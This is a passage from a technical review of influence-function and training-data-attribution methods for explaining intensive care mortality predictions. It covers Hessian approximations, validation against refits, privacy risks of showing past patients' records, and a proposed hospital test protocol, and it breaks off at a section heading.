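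Small batches are a particular problem when deaths are rare. Epifano and colleagues trained on data in which only 8% of patients died, and they multiplied the loss for each death by 14.8 to compensate. A random batch of ten of these patients has a 43% chance of containing no deaths, and the curvature estimated from such a batch can be far too low.

### Simplifying the Hessian

Another way to reduce computation is to keep only part of the Hessian. The simplest version keeps the diagonal, which has one number per parameter, and ignores how the parameters interact. Suppose that creatinine and blood urea nitrogen have a correlation of 0.8, and that their block of the Hessian has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. If a training patient's gradient is +1 for one parameter and −1 for the other, the full inverse gives parameter changes of +5 and −5, while the diagonal version gives +1 and −1. If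 the gradient is +1 for both, the diagonal version gives nearly twice the correct change. The diagonal version therefore understates the influence of patients whose two kidney measurements disagree, who may be the ones a doctor would find informative.

TracIn replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, so a training patient's score is the dot product of two gradients. It sums these products over several copies of the model that the developers saved during training, weighting each by the learning rate at that point. Grad-Dot uses only the final model. Both methods are fast, but neither accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrain each parameter.

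A last-layer calculation treats every layer before the output layer as fixed. This leaves a logistic regression on the 112 values from the final hidden layer, with 113 parameters and a Hessian of 12,769 entries. The calculation loses nothing if the developers trained only the last layer, as Koh and Liang did with their image network. Epifano and colleagues trained every layer, so a last-layer calculation would leave out 99.8% of the parameters and any effect a training patient had on them.

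K-FAC keeps more of the Hessian's structure by treating each layer separately and describing it with two small matrices. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. The layer's block of the Hessian is approximately their Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. For the middle layer of the mortality network, two matrices of 198 by 198 replace a block of 1.5 billion entries. The whole network needs about 180,000 numbers, or less than a megabyte. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and assumes that a layer's inputs are unrelated to the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC partly corrects for the second assumption by measuring the curvature along each direction that K-FAC identifies.

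The main computation in EK-FAC is the initial setup, which grows with the cube of the layer width according to *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025). This is trivial for layers of about 200 units, and the paper finds EK-FAC most efficient when many index patients or training examples share the setup. But in the experiments of *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), influence estimates were less accurate with EK-FAC than with the full Hessian, and less accurate still with K-FAC. These gaps widened in deeper networks.

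### Projecting gradients and doing the work in advance

Storing the training gradients becomes a problem for larger networks. The mortality network has 200,000 of them, one per patient, and each has 64,166 entries, so storing them all would take 51 GB. TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, which keeps the dot products between gradients roughly the same. Shortening each gradient to 1,000 numbers reduces the storage to 0.8 GB.

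In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) divide the method into three main approximations. TRAK first replaces the network with a linear approximation around its fitted parameters, which turns it into a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients. It then compresses the gradients into fewer numbers and applies a leave-one-out formula with a leverage correction like the one in the previous section. Park and colleagues drop the correction in practice because it made little difference. Tong and colleagues prove that the first two steps can introduce large errors, so TRAK does not preserve the exact ranking of training examples, although it still separates strong influences from weak ones. The proof of this separation compares an example's influence on itself with its influence on an unrelated example. A new patient in intensive care is not in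 the training data, so the result is weaker evidence that TRAK correctly ranks past patients by their influence on that patient's prediction.

TRAK works best when developers train several copies of the network and average the results, which multiplies the computation. In Nautiyal's tests (*Traceprop*, 2026), TRAK with five saved models took 691 seconds on a GPU for an image classifier. In Deng and colleagues' benchmark, influence functions ran out of time or memory on all three larger networks (4.8 to 13.3 million parameters), and only TRAK with several copies gave useful results.

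Recent methods move work from prediction time to training time. Training already calculates gradients and then discards them. Traceprop saves a shortened version of each gradient, along with the statistics for K-FAC. On a language model with a billion parameters, this added 2.6% to the training time, compared with 10.7% for the fastest setting of an existing tool, LogIX. With 6.9 billion parameters, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%. Developers have to install such a tool before training begins, so a hospital with a finished model would have to retrain it.

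In *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, Ma and Nyarko (2025) simulate the effect of each training example in advance. They give the example slightly more weight, continue training for a few steps and store the change in the parameters, then do the same with slightly less weight. To score that example for a new case, they run the model once with each set of changed parameters and compare the two outputs. On a network with 110,000 parameters, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps per example. The mortality network took only 127 steps to fit, so if every simulated step used all the training data, preparing all 200,000 patients would take more computation than leave-one-out retraining. The method is better suited to following a few training examples across very many predictions.

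Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, instead train a separate model, AirRep, to predict influence. They create its training data by fitting models to different subsets of the original data and measuring how the predictions change. On language models, AirRep matched the best gradient-based methods and was nearly 100 times more efficient at prediction time. It would add little for a network with 12 inputs, because conjugate gradients or LiSSA can already estimate influence in seconds or minutes. It could be useful for a hospital model that takes clinical notes as input.

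### Boosted trees and other exceptions

Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, note that boosted trees such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost generally outperform neural networks on tables of measurements. A boosted model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts patients into groups called leaves by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether lactate exceeds 4, and each leaf adds a number to the log-odds. The questions change in jumps when the training data change, so they have no gradient and the ordinary influence formula does not apply.

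The numbers in the leaves do vary smoothly with the weight of each training patient. For example, a leaf might hold 40 training patients, all with a predicted risk of 10% at that stage, of whom 8 died. With a common formula for leaf values, a penalty of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, this leaf adds 0.087 to the log-odds. Removing one of the patients who died reduces this to 0.069, which lowers the log-odds of any index patient in the leaf by 0.018, provided the tree's questions stay the same.

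LeafRefit recalculates every leaf in this way. LeafInfluence, from *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (2018), estimates the result with derivatives. Both must trace the effects from tree to tree, because a change in one leaf alters the predictions the next tree depends on. With T trees, LeafInfluence takes on the order of Tn³ operations to score all n training patients. Brophy and colleagues found that both methods took longer to set up than leave-one-out retraining on their smaller datasets.

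Their own method, BoostIn, ignores those consequences. It adds up a training patient's direct effect in each tree where that patient and the index patient share a leaf, which takes on the order of Tn operations. With 100 trees and 200,000 patients, that is about 20 million operations, compared with 8 × 10¹⁷ for LeafInfluence. In tests on real datasets, BoostIn was more than 10,000 times faster, and its estimates were at least as good in most comparisons. It still assumes that removing a patient leaves every question in every tree unchanged, so it can miss a patient whose removal would move a threshold.

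BoostIn also needs adjusting for use at the bedside, because it multiplies the effect in each tree by the slope of the index patient's loss at that stage, which depends on whether the patient later died. Switching from loss to log-odds removes this slope. That can change the ranking of the scores because the slope differs from tree to tree, whereas in logistic regression the switch rescales all the scores equally. A hospital that adapted BoostIn to log-odds would need to test the new version separately.

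The ordinary influence function formula requires a loss that splits into a separate term for each patient. Cox regression, a standard model for the time until death, has parameter gradients, but its loss does not split this way because it compares each patient who dies with everyone still at risk at that moment. *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (2024) extends influence functions to such losses.

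For a random forest, or any other model without a suitable formula, developers can fit many models to random subsets of the training data, then compare predictions from the models whose subsets included a given patient with predictions from the rest. Brophy and colleagues used 4,000 models, each fitted to 70% of the data. The method did well on smaller datasets but less well when they added larger ones. One patient among 200,000 has a tiny effect, which ordinary variation between subsets can easily hide.

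### Weights, records and versions

Each part of the formula requires access to different information. Calculating ∇f requires the model's parameters and the index patient's measurements. Calculating the Hessian requires the parameters and all the training records, unless the developers saved it. Calculating ∇L requires the record and outcome of each training patient whose influence the hospital wants to know.

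The records must also be in the form in which the model received them. Epifano and colleagues reduced about 200 variables to 12, filled in missing values statistically and standardized every measurement. Someone who started again from the raw database and filled in different values would calculate gradients from slightly different data than the model was fitted to. The training settings matter just as much. Without the weight of 14.8 on deaths, the gradient of every training patient who died would be 14.8 times too small, and survivors would wrongly dominate the list of influential patients.

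For their other network, Epifano and colleagues balanced the classes by leaving out many of the survivors. Those patients are in the database but weren't used to fit the final parameters, so removing them would have no direct effect. To exclude them from the calculation, a hospital needs a list of the patients who remained in the training set. It also needs the version of the model that made the prediction, because an update changes the parameters, the Hessian and possibly the training patients.

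Scoring a patient's measurements requires less access to past patients' data at the bedside than explaining a prediction with a list of past patients. Epifano and colleagues' app shows the effect of altering each measurement, averaged over all the training patients. That average can be calculated in advance and combined with the inverse Hessian in a table of 64,166 by 12 numbers, about 3 MB. An app with this table could score a new patient's measurements without storing any past patient's record, whereas an app that lists past patients would need at least some information about each of them.

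### When the vendor keeps the model closed

Outside researchers sometimes know how a model works in general but cannot obtain its parameters. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could train a substitute on the same data and calculate influence from it. They scored each substitute by how well its influence estimates predicted the outputs of the original type of model after retraining on random subsets of the data. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance.

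A substitute for the image network ResNet-9 scored 0.32 when it had the same design, 0.28 with a quarter of the parameters, and 0.21 with 1.5% of them. The larger ResNet-18, from the same broad family, scored only 0.10, and a logistic regression scored 0.05. Training the substitutes to imitate the original model's outputs made little difference. Two models can therefore give similar predictions while depending on different training examples. This is a reason not to explain a vendor's neural network with a simple model that copies its predicted risks.

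All these experiments assume access to the training data. A hospital that buys a mortality model can often obtain predictions but not see the patient records used to train it. It could fit a substitute model to its own past patients, but the resulting list of influential patients would explain the substitute, not the vendor's model. Feature attribution remains possible, because SHAP and LIME can work from the model's outputs alone. The hospital can also show similar patients from its own records, as long as the display makes clear that the vendor's model may not have been trained on them.

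Two forms of limited disclosure would let the hospital do more. The vendor could calculate influence on its own computers and return only the removal effects, with descriptions of the training patients vague enough to protect their identities. For a logistic regression, the vendor could instead publish the parameters and their covariance matrix V. The hospital could then use the formula from the SAS manual to estimate how *adding* one of its own past patients to the training data would change a prediction, though this would not identify the patients used to train the current model.

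### Federated learning and differential privacy

Federated learning lets hospitals train a model together without pooling their records. Each hospital trains the shared model on its own patients' data and sends only the parameter updates to a central server, which combines them. Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* that this approach blocks training data attribution, including influence functions. Attribution depends on drawing conclusions about the training data, which federated learning is meant to prevent. They conclude that explanations of such a model can refer to its inputs or internal workings, but not to the data used to train it.

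That conclusion holds for anyone outside the participating hospitals, but the calculation does not require pooled records. The Hessian for all the hospitals is a weighted average of their separate Hessians. A server could combine these, calculate s for an index patient and send it to every hospital, which would score its own past patients. A doctor might see the influential patients from her own hospital and only a total for the others. This arrangement still leaks information, because in a logistic regression s is the inverse Hessian multiplied by the index patient's measurements, so any hospital that knows the Hessian can work out those measurements. The hospitals would also need enough computing power. Hatherley and colleagues quote a review of medical federated learning which found that most studies relied on GPUs at the site of the data, and that most hospitals do not have them.

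Differential privacy conflicts with influence functions more directly. It guarantees that adding or removing any one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor. It therefore limits the effect that an influence function measures. Developers usually achieve the guarantee by capping each patient's gradient and adding random noise during training. If the guarantee is strong, removing any one patient has a small effect compared with the noise, and a ranked list of influential patients would mostly reflect chance. Hatherley and colleagues add that differential privacy tends to make models less accurate and can widen the differences in accuracy between groups of patients.

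### Showing a past patient's record

An explanation that displays past patients' records reveals that those patients were in the training data. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to discover this from the model's behaviour. Anyone who recognises a patient in the displayed records learns it without an attack, along with that patient's measurements and outcome.

Influence functions make it more likely that staff will recognise a patient, because they tend to select unusual cases, such as patient B in the earlier table, who survived a lactate of 11. At a small hospital, a nurse might remember that case from the age, lactate and outcome, even with the name and dates removed. Using a public database such as MIMIC-III does not remove the problem, because researchers must sign an agreement that forbids attempts to identify patients, and a bedside display would show those records to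 staff who never signed it.

Patients may also object to the use of their records even if nobody recognises them. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of the 1.6 million medical records that Britain's National Health Service shared with Google's DeepMind for a kidney disease app. The information commissioner criticised the arrangement because patients could not reasonably have expected that use. Showing a patient's record to a stranger's doctor as the reason for a prediction is arguably even further from what people expect when they go into hospital. But Hatherley and colleagues also cite research in which many patients accepted less control over their data in exchange for research with public benefits.

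A hospital can reduce the risk by showing less detail. It can give age in ten-year bands and lactate as a range, and hide any record whose displayed values match fewer than, say, ten training patients. This rule would often hide the most influential patients, because they are unusual. The hospital can also show the influence of a group, for example that 15 past patients over 70 who survived a lactate above 8 together lowered the predicted risk by two percentage points. The doctor would learn what kind of past patient affected the prediction without seeing any individual, although influence estimates are less accurate for groups.

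Another way to protect privacy in case-based explanations is to generate an artificial case that keeps the medically important features of a real one but not the details that could identify the patient. This suits explanations by similarity better than explanations by influence, because an artificial patient was never in the training data and so has no removal effect. The display would have to attach the real patient's removal effect to an altered record, and the alterations could hide the feature that made the patient influential.

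### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on the type of model and then on how many predictions the hospital wants to explain. A calculation that takes several minutes per patient is acceptable for a few difficult cases a week, but it makes sense to do more of the computation in advance if the hospital wants an explanation for every admission.

| Model | Suitable method | Main cost or limitation |
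|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, up to a few thousand parameters | Exact Hessian with the leverage correction | Less than a second for 13 parameters; the developers can refit the model to check the top patients |
| Cox regression | Influence function for losses that do not split by patient | Needs specialised software |
| Neural network with up to about 100,000 parameters | Conjugate gradients or LiSSA for occasional use, EK-FAC for many index patients | Needs damping and tests against refits |
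| Network with only its last layer trained on the hospital's data | Exact Hessian for the last layer | Says nothing about the data behind the earlier layers |
| Network with millions of parameters | TRAK with several trained copies, or gradients saved during training | Order of the list is unreliable; copies multiply the training cost |
| Boosted trees | BoostIn | Assumes that the questions in the trees stay the same |
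| Random forest or other model | Refitting without selected patients, or fitting many random subsets | Subsets lose precision as the dataset grows |
| Vendor's closed model | Influence calculated by the vendor; otherwise feature attribution | Hospital cannot check the vendor's calculation |
| Federated model | Each hospital scores its own past patients | Needs an agreement and shares information about the index patient |

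## Testing whether the influence estimates are correct

To test an influence estimate, developers remove the training patient, refit the model and check whether the index patient's prediction changes by the estimated amount. The estimates usually pass this test in a logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters. For neural networks, researchers have disagreed since 2020 about how often the estimates fail, and about whether the failures come from errors in the estimates or problems with the tests.

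### Comparing estimates with refits

One match could be luck, so developers repeat the test for several dozen training patients and plot the actual changes against the estimated ones. Correct estimates fall on the diagonal. Each refit must use the same data preparation, penalty and case weights as the original model.

A refit can start from scratch (a cold start) or from the finished model's parameters (a warm start), which is much faster. A penalized logistic regression has only one best fit, so both reach the same parameters. A neural network can have many equally good fits, and the two kinds of refit may reach different ones.

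Researchers usually summarize the plot with a single number. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Rank correlation, also called Spearman correlation, replaces every value with its rank and correlates the ranks. Both run from −1 to 1, but they can differ widely. For the six-patient model, the estimated and actual changes in slope have a Pearson correlation of 0.998 and a rank correlation of 0.64. Four of the six removals have such similar effects that small errors in the estimates change their order.

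Rank correlation can also overstate the accuracy of the estimates. If the estimated effects of four patients are 1, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points and the actual effects are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 4, the rank correlation is a perfect 1. Neither correlation detects an error in overall scale. Adding damping of 1 to the six-patient Hessian shrinks every estimate to a quarter but leaves both correlations unchanged. A doctor would read that removing a patient changes the risk by one percentage point when the actual change is about four.

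Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, therefore compare predicted and actual changes with R², which does depend on scale:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − estimated)² / Σ(actual − mean actual)²

They study changes to recorded outcomes rather than removals, but the measure works for both. In the six-patient model, damping lowers R² from 0.98 to about 0.3.

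### The linear datamodeling score

Most recent research uses a test that leaves out many examples at once. The developers draw perhaps 100 random subsets of the training patients, each containing half of them. For a given index patient, they add up the influence scores of the patients in each subset, where a positive score means that including a patient raises the index patient's predicted risk. They rank the subsets by these sums to predict which will give the index patient the lowest risk and which the highest. They then fit the model to each subset several times, average its outputs for the index patient, and rank the subsets by these averages. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, averaged over many index patients.

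The score is a rank correlation, so it ignores scale. Averaging over index patients can also hide those for whom the estimates are useless. Because each subset leaves out half the data, a good score shows that the estimates are informative when added up over thousands of patients, but it does not show that the ten patients on a doctor's screen are the right ones.

The score also tests only sums of individual influence estimates. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that two different descriptions of how examples act together can produce the same individual estimates, so the test cannot distinguish them. Real effects do not simply add up, as patients 3 and 4 showed and *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains. For example, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) note in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data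 Attribution* that sums over-count near-duplicates. Hospital databases contain many near-duplicates, since the same person may be admitted several times with similar measurements.

### The dispute over neural networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, first tested influence estimates on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species with four measurements each, which is small enough to calculate the exact Hessian. They picked the test flower with the highest loss, removed influential training flowers one at a time, and refitted the network from its already trained parameters after each removal. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between the estimated and actual changes in the test flower's loss was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. Widening the layer from 8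 to 50 units reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also did worse. The loss curved more sharply in the deeper networks, which may make the straight-line approximation less accurate.

They then used pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The table gives rank correlations for the 40 most influential training pictures in networks trained with weight decay. The networks get deeper from top to bottom.

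| Network | MNIST, test picture with highest loss | MNIST, test picture with median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 2,600 parameters | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet, 44,000 parameters | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The estimates were mostly worse for the picture with median loss, which is more relevant to a hospital because most index patients are ordinary cases. Results also varied widely between test pictures, with rank correlations from 0.38 to 0.92 in the small network. Weight decay helped less consistently than on Iris. For the high-loss picture, ResNet18 scored 0.69 without weight decay and 0.42 with it.

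Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found no statistically significant effect of width or depth, and noted that Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests. This weakens the Iris evidence, though it doesn't prove that size is harmless. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they confirmed the earlier poor results. Only a small, fully connected network on MNIST had a significant correlation, and the correlation fell sharply in larger networks.

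They suspected that the validation procedure was at least partly to blame. Their most striking evidence is a pair of plots, one for an Iris network and one for an MNIST network, showing estimated and actual changes in loss for training examples ordered by the estimate. The two sets of points follow each other closely in the Iris plot, apart from their scale, but differ widely in the MNIST plot. The rank correlation is about 0.85 in both, so a hospital could not tell from this number alone whether its estimates followed the actual changes closely or differed widely from them.

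Epifano and colleagues also questioned the warm start. During refitting, the Iris network's test loss settled smoothly, but the MNIST network's loss jumped, as if the network had left its original minimum. Basu and colleagues had found similar results with warm and cold starts, so the two teams disagree here too. Removing one picture from MNIST may also have almost no effect to measure, because it is only about 1/60,000 of the data, whereas one flower is 1/150 of the Iris data.

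Epifano and colleagues concluded from this that there was no evidence that the explanations were inaccurate. That is a fair defence of influence functions as a research topic, but a faulty test can't show that the explanations are accurate either, and a doctor needs evidence that they are.

### The question that influence functions answer

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offered a different explanation. They split the gap between a cold-start refit and an influence estimate into five parts:

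1. The estimate describes changes near the finished model, as a warm start does, and not a new fit from scratch.
2. Damping keeps the parameters close to their current values.
3. The network has usually not reached its minimum, so a refit also includes the effect of extra training.
4. The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
5. Software such as LiSSA solves the equations only approximately.

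For logistic regressions on a cancer dataset and a diabetes dataset, all five parts were very small. In the neural networks, the first three made up most of the gap. Bae and colleagues argue that these are not calculation errors, because they come from asking a different question. The question corresponds to finding the parameters θ that minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ D(prediction for patient i, current prediction for patient i) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

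where θˢ stands for the current parameters and λ for the damping. D measures how far a prediction has moved from its current value. For a model that predicts probabilities, using D is equivalent to replacing every recorded outcome with the model's own predicted risk, so the current model starts out as a perfect fit. The second term then rewards a worse fit to patient z. In words, the question is how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to fit patient z slightly less well, while keeping all its parameters and its predictions for the training patients close to what they are now.

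The influence estimates matched the solution to the adjusted problem much more closely than they matched refits of the model. For a network with two hidden layers on MNIST, their rank correlation was 0.99 with the solution to the adjusted problem, 0.35 with warm-start refits and 0.01 with cold-start refits. For ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.76, 0.09 and −0.06. Each comparison used only 20 randomly chosen training examples. Most of these probably had little effect on the test loss, which would have made agreement with the refits harder to achieve.

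A doctor is unlikely to ask this question. If she wants to know how much the 49% depends on patient A, she most naturally means what the model would have predicted if patient A had never been in the data, which a cold-start refit answers. The first question still has some merit, because she is using one particular model and a refit may change its prediction for reasons unrelated to patient A. Bae and colleagues argue that influence estimates are more useful than refits to the extent that the difference between them comes from extra training. But the answer to the first question also depends on λ, which developers often choose to make the calculation stable and which has no clinical meaning.

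Answering the adjusted question may be enough for a developer looking for wrongly recorded outcomes. But a bedside display based on a neural network should not show 47.9% as what the risk would have been without patient A unless refits of the model have confirmed it.

### When chance outweighs a patient

Training a neural network normally involves random starting parameters and a random order of training examples, so two networks fitted to the same patients can predict different risks for the same index patient. A penalized logistic regression fitted to its minimum does not have this problem.

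Suppose the index patient's predicted risk varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and removing the most influential training patient changes the average risk by 0.1 points. With R runs on the full data and R runs without that patient, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(2/R). Reducing it to 0.05 points takes 1,800 runs of each kind, which is 60 hours for one training patient at a minute per run. If removing a group of patients changes the risk by 2 points, 18 runs of each kind reduce the standard error to 0.5 points.

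Basu and colleagues saw a related problem on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training pictures, where influence estimates had correlations below 0.15 with the results of refitting. When they continued training for two more passes without removing any pictures, the loss fell by 0.679 on one test picture and rose by 0.066 on another. Changes like these can be much larger than the effect of removing one picture, so they recommended testing the removal of groups instead.

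Variation between runs also lowers the linear datamodeling score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the relation for Pearson correlation:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + noise ratio / R)

The noise ratio is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance between subsets. Its median was 3.43 for an image network on CIFAR-10, and 0.19 and 0.39 for two language models. On the image network, even perfect estimates would score only 0.77 with the usual five runs per subset, and 0.48 with one run.

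Two runs per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it. Vary and colleagues reproduced the standard five-run score with the same accuracy using two to five times fewer runs. They also corrected a bias from using few subsets. With this correction, 32 subsets gave results as accurate as 96 without it. These reductions matter because such tests typically take hundreds or thousands of refits, according to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025).

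Some researchers doubt that removing one example is the right standard. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, summarize the objections that the result is very sensitive to randomness in training and tends to miss the effects of groups of examples. For example, a model may depend heavily on 300 similar patients together without depending heavily on any one of them.

### Following the training run

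Another response is to estimate how a patient affects the training process. Each training step changes the parameters to reduce the loss on a batch of patients. When patient z is in the batch, the step includes a small push from z, and every later step multiplies that push by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. This method, called unrolling, traces all these pushes to the end of training. It does not require the network to have reached a minimum, but storing every step takes too much memory for large networks.

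Bae, Lin and colleagues, in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, published a cheaper version called SOURCE in 2024. It divides training into a few segments and uses the average gradient and Hessian in each. For a direction in which the loss has curvature σ, the ordinary influence function multiplies the gradient by 1/σ. With a single segment of K steps, SOURCE multiplies it by

(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

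With a learning rate η of 0.1 and K = 100 steps, the two factors are almost equal at a curvature of 1. At a curvature of 0.001, the ordinary factor is 1,000 and the SOURCE factor is about 10, because 100 steps are too few for the parameters to move far in such a flat direction. Damping of 1/(ηK), here 0.1, has nearly the same effect. Developers therefore have a reason to choose this damping value, and the influence function with this damping is roughly a special case of SOURCE with one segment.

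SOURCE estimates the average effect over many possible training runs, which is closer to what the doctor wants to know. With scores from a single trained network, SOURCE had a higher linear datamodeling score than influence functions, TRAK and TracIn on every task, including a regression on tabular data. Its advantage was largest when training had stopped early or had several stages. With scores averaged over ten networks, it scored highest on every task except CIFAR-10. The standard version takes the computation of an influence function multiplied by the number of saved copies of the network, which was up to six in these tests. A hospital can use this version only if the developers kept those copies.

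The formula must also match how the developers trained the network. Most unrolling methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers now commonly use AdamW, which keeps a running average of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each parameter. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for AdamW and tests it by leaving an example out of one training step and replaying the rest of the run. For one MNIST network with a learning rate of 0.0001, this version raised the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects from 0.12 to 0.51.

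Using the right optimizer did not always make the estimates accurate. For another MNIST network, the corrected method reached 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 but only 0.21 at 0.001, the starting rate Epifano and colleagues used. Larger steps make the linear approximation worse, and the errors accumulate over a long run. The test was also easier than comparing against a full refit, because replaying the same run removes most of the chance variation that a refit would include.

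Lyu and colleagues find that error also arises in directions where the loss is nearly flat, because the inverse Hessian can turn a small gradient there into a huge parameter change. They therefore change only the parameters most relevant to the removed data, about 10% of all parameters in their experiments. They also propose a solver that needs no damping and leaves a much smaller error than earlier solvers. But in the networks that Bae and colleagues examined, solver error was a small part of the gap between influence estimates and refits, so a better solver alone is unlikely to close it.

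### Underestimates in logistic regression

Logistic regression avoids most of these difficulties, but its influence estimates can still be too small if the model has many parameters. Rescaled influence functions, the leverage correction described earlier, address this. In a model with 60 parameters, 300 training patients and no penalty, the average leverage is 0.2, so for a typical patient the ordinary estimate is about 20% smaller than the corrected one.

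Rubinstein and Hopkins tested when the correction matters. On film reviews described by 512 numbers each, the ordinary and corrected formulas agreed when there were far more reviews than parameters, but the ordinary one became less accurate as they used fewer reviews. On 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish with 2,048 parameters, the ordinary formula was accurate only with a strong penalty. They also added a mislabelled picture to the training data, and the corrected formula better estimated how removing it would change the model's output for that picture.

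Predicted and actual effects can correlate highly despite underestimates of this kind, so these authors plot one against the other with the diagonal drawn in. For groups, the corrected formula still adds up individual effects. A more accurate method recalculates the Hessian with the whole group removed and takes one step towards the new minimum, but it requires solving a new set of equations for every group.

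### A test protocol for a hospital model

None of this research establishes how accurate influence estimates must be for clinical use. Researchers have checked the estimates on medical data for a ridge regression in UK Biobank and for the mortality app, and later sections describe the results. The numbers below are a reasonable starting point for a model with 200,000 training patients, but they are not an established standard.

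| Part of the test | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Fits on the full data | 1 | 20, with different random seeds |
| Index patients | 30, across the range of predicted risk | 10, across the range of predicted risk |
| Single removals for each index patient | The 10 most influential and 10 random training patients, one refit each | Only where the estimated effect is large enough to measure |
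| Group removals for each index patient | The 10, 50 and 200 most influential, one refit each | The 200 most influential and 200 matched patients, 20 refits each |
| Random halves of the data | Not needed | 100, with two seeds each and the noise correction |

The developers should choose index patients at random within each band of predicted risk, rather than choosing the cases with the highest loss, and measure the change in log-odds. They can use the randomly chosen training patients to check that those the formula ranks as unimportant really are. In the group test for a neural network, the matched patients should include the same number of deaths as the influential group, because removing many deaths lowers most predicted risks regardless of who the patients were.

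For the logistic regression, the 600 single removals take less than three minutes at the speed assumed in the previous section. A hospital can also run full leave-one-out retraining once, which takes 13 hours and checks the whole ranking. For a neural network that takes a minute to fit, the 20 full fits, 400 group refits and 200 fits on random halves take about ten hours.

A hospital should not show the list of past patients for a logistic regression if more than 5% of the displayed effects have the wrong sign, or if more than 10% differ from their refit values by over 20%. Estimates for a model with this many patients should be nearly exact, so a failure is probably due to a software error, such as a reversed sign or a penalty that differs between the formula and the refit. The developers can correct the error and repeat the test.

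For a neural network, any of these results should keep the list off the screen:

- The risk varies more between full fits than the estimated effect of the patients on the list, and the developers cannot afford enough refits to measure that effect.
- Removing the 200 most influential patients does not move the risk in the predicted direction, or moves it no further than removing the matched patients.
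- The corrected linear datamodeling score is below 0.5 for any band of risk. At that level the estimates account for only about a quarter of the variation between subsets.
- Five networks with different seeds give lists of ten patients that share fewer than five on average. Chance in training then decides much of who appears.

If only the first of these occurs, the hospital can still report the effect of a group it has tested by refitting, without giving an effect for any single patient. The developers should repeat the whole test whenever they update the model.

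## Influence functions in intensive care mortality prediction

Most of the published research on influence functions in intensive care mortality prediction comes from one group, at Rowan University and Cooper University Hospital in New Jersey. The group built a mortality model on the eICU database in 2020, and from January 2021 it ran an app that gave doctors a predicted risk and an explanation for each patient they entered. The app calculates the explanation from individual past patients but doesn't show them to the doctor. It shows one score per measurement, so the explanation is a feature attribution.

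### From past patients to a score for each measurement

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an Explainable Mortality Prediction Model*, started from a formula in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Suppose that the developers slightly changed the measurements of one training patient z and refitted the model. The index patient's loss would change at the rate

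I(z) = −∇L(index patient, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇L(z, θ̂)

The last factor is a table of how the training patient's gradient changes with each of that patient's measurements. It has a row for each parameter and a column for each measurement, so I(z) is a list with one number per measurement. Koh and Liang used this list to find tiny changes to a training image that would make a model misclassify a chosen test image.

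Epifano and colleagues average the list over all N training patients:

local score = (1/N) [I(z₁) + I(z₂) + … + I(z_N)]

The global score, which describes the model as a whole, uses the average loss over the test set instead of the index patient's loss. The averaging step discards the separate numbers for each past patient, which a hospital could have used to list the patients whose lactate mattered most.

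The group presents its main technical advance as carrying the gradients back through the whole network to the original measurements. Koh and Liang had trained only the last layer of their image network but noted that their formula for altering inputs already requires differentiating through all the layers. The averaging and the medical use are newer. In the 2020 study, the group calculated influence with respect to the output layer's parameters only and used LiSSA for the inverse Hessian. It also chose the SELU activation function over the more common ReLU because the Hessian requires second derivatives.

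### What the averaged score measures

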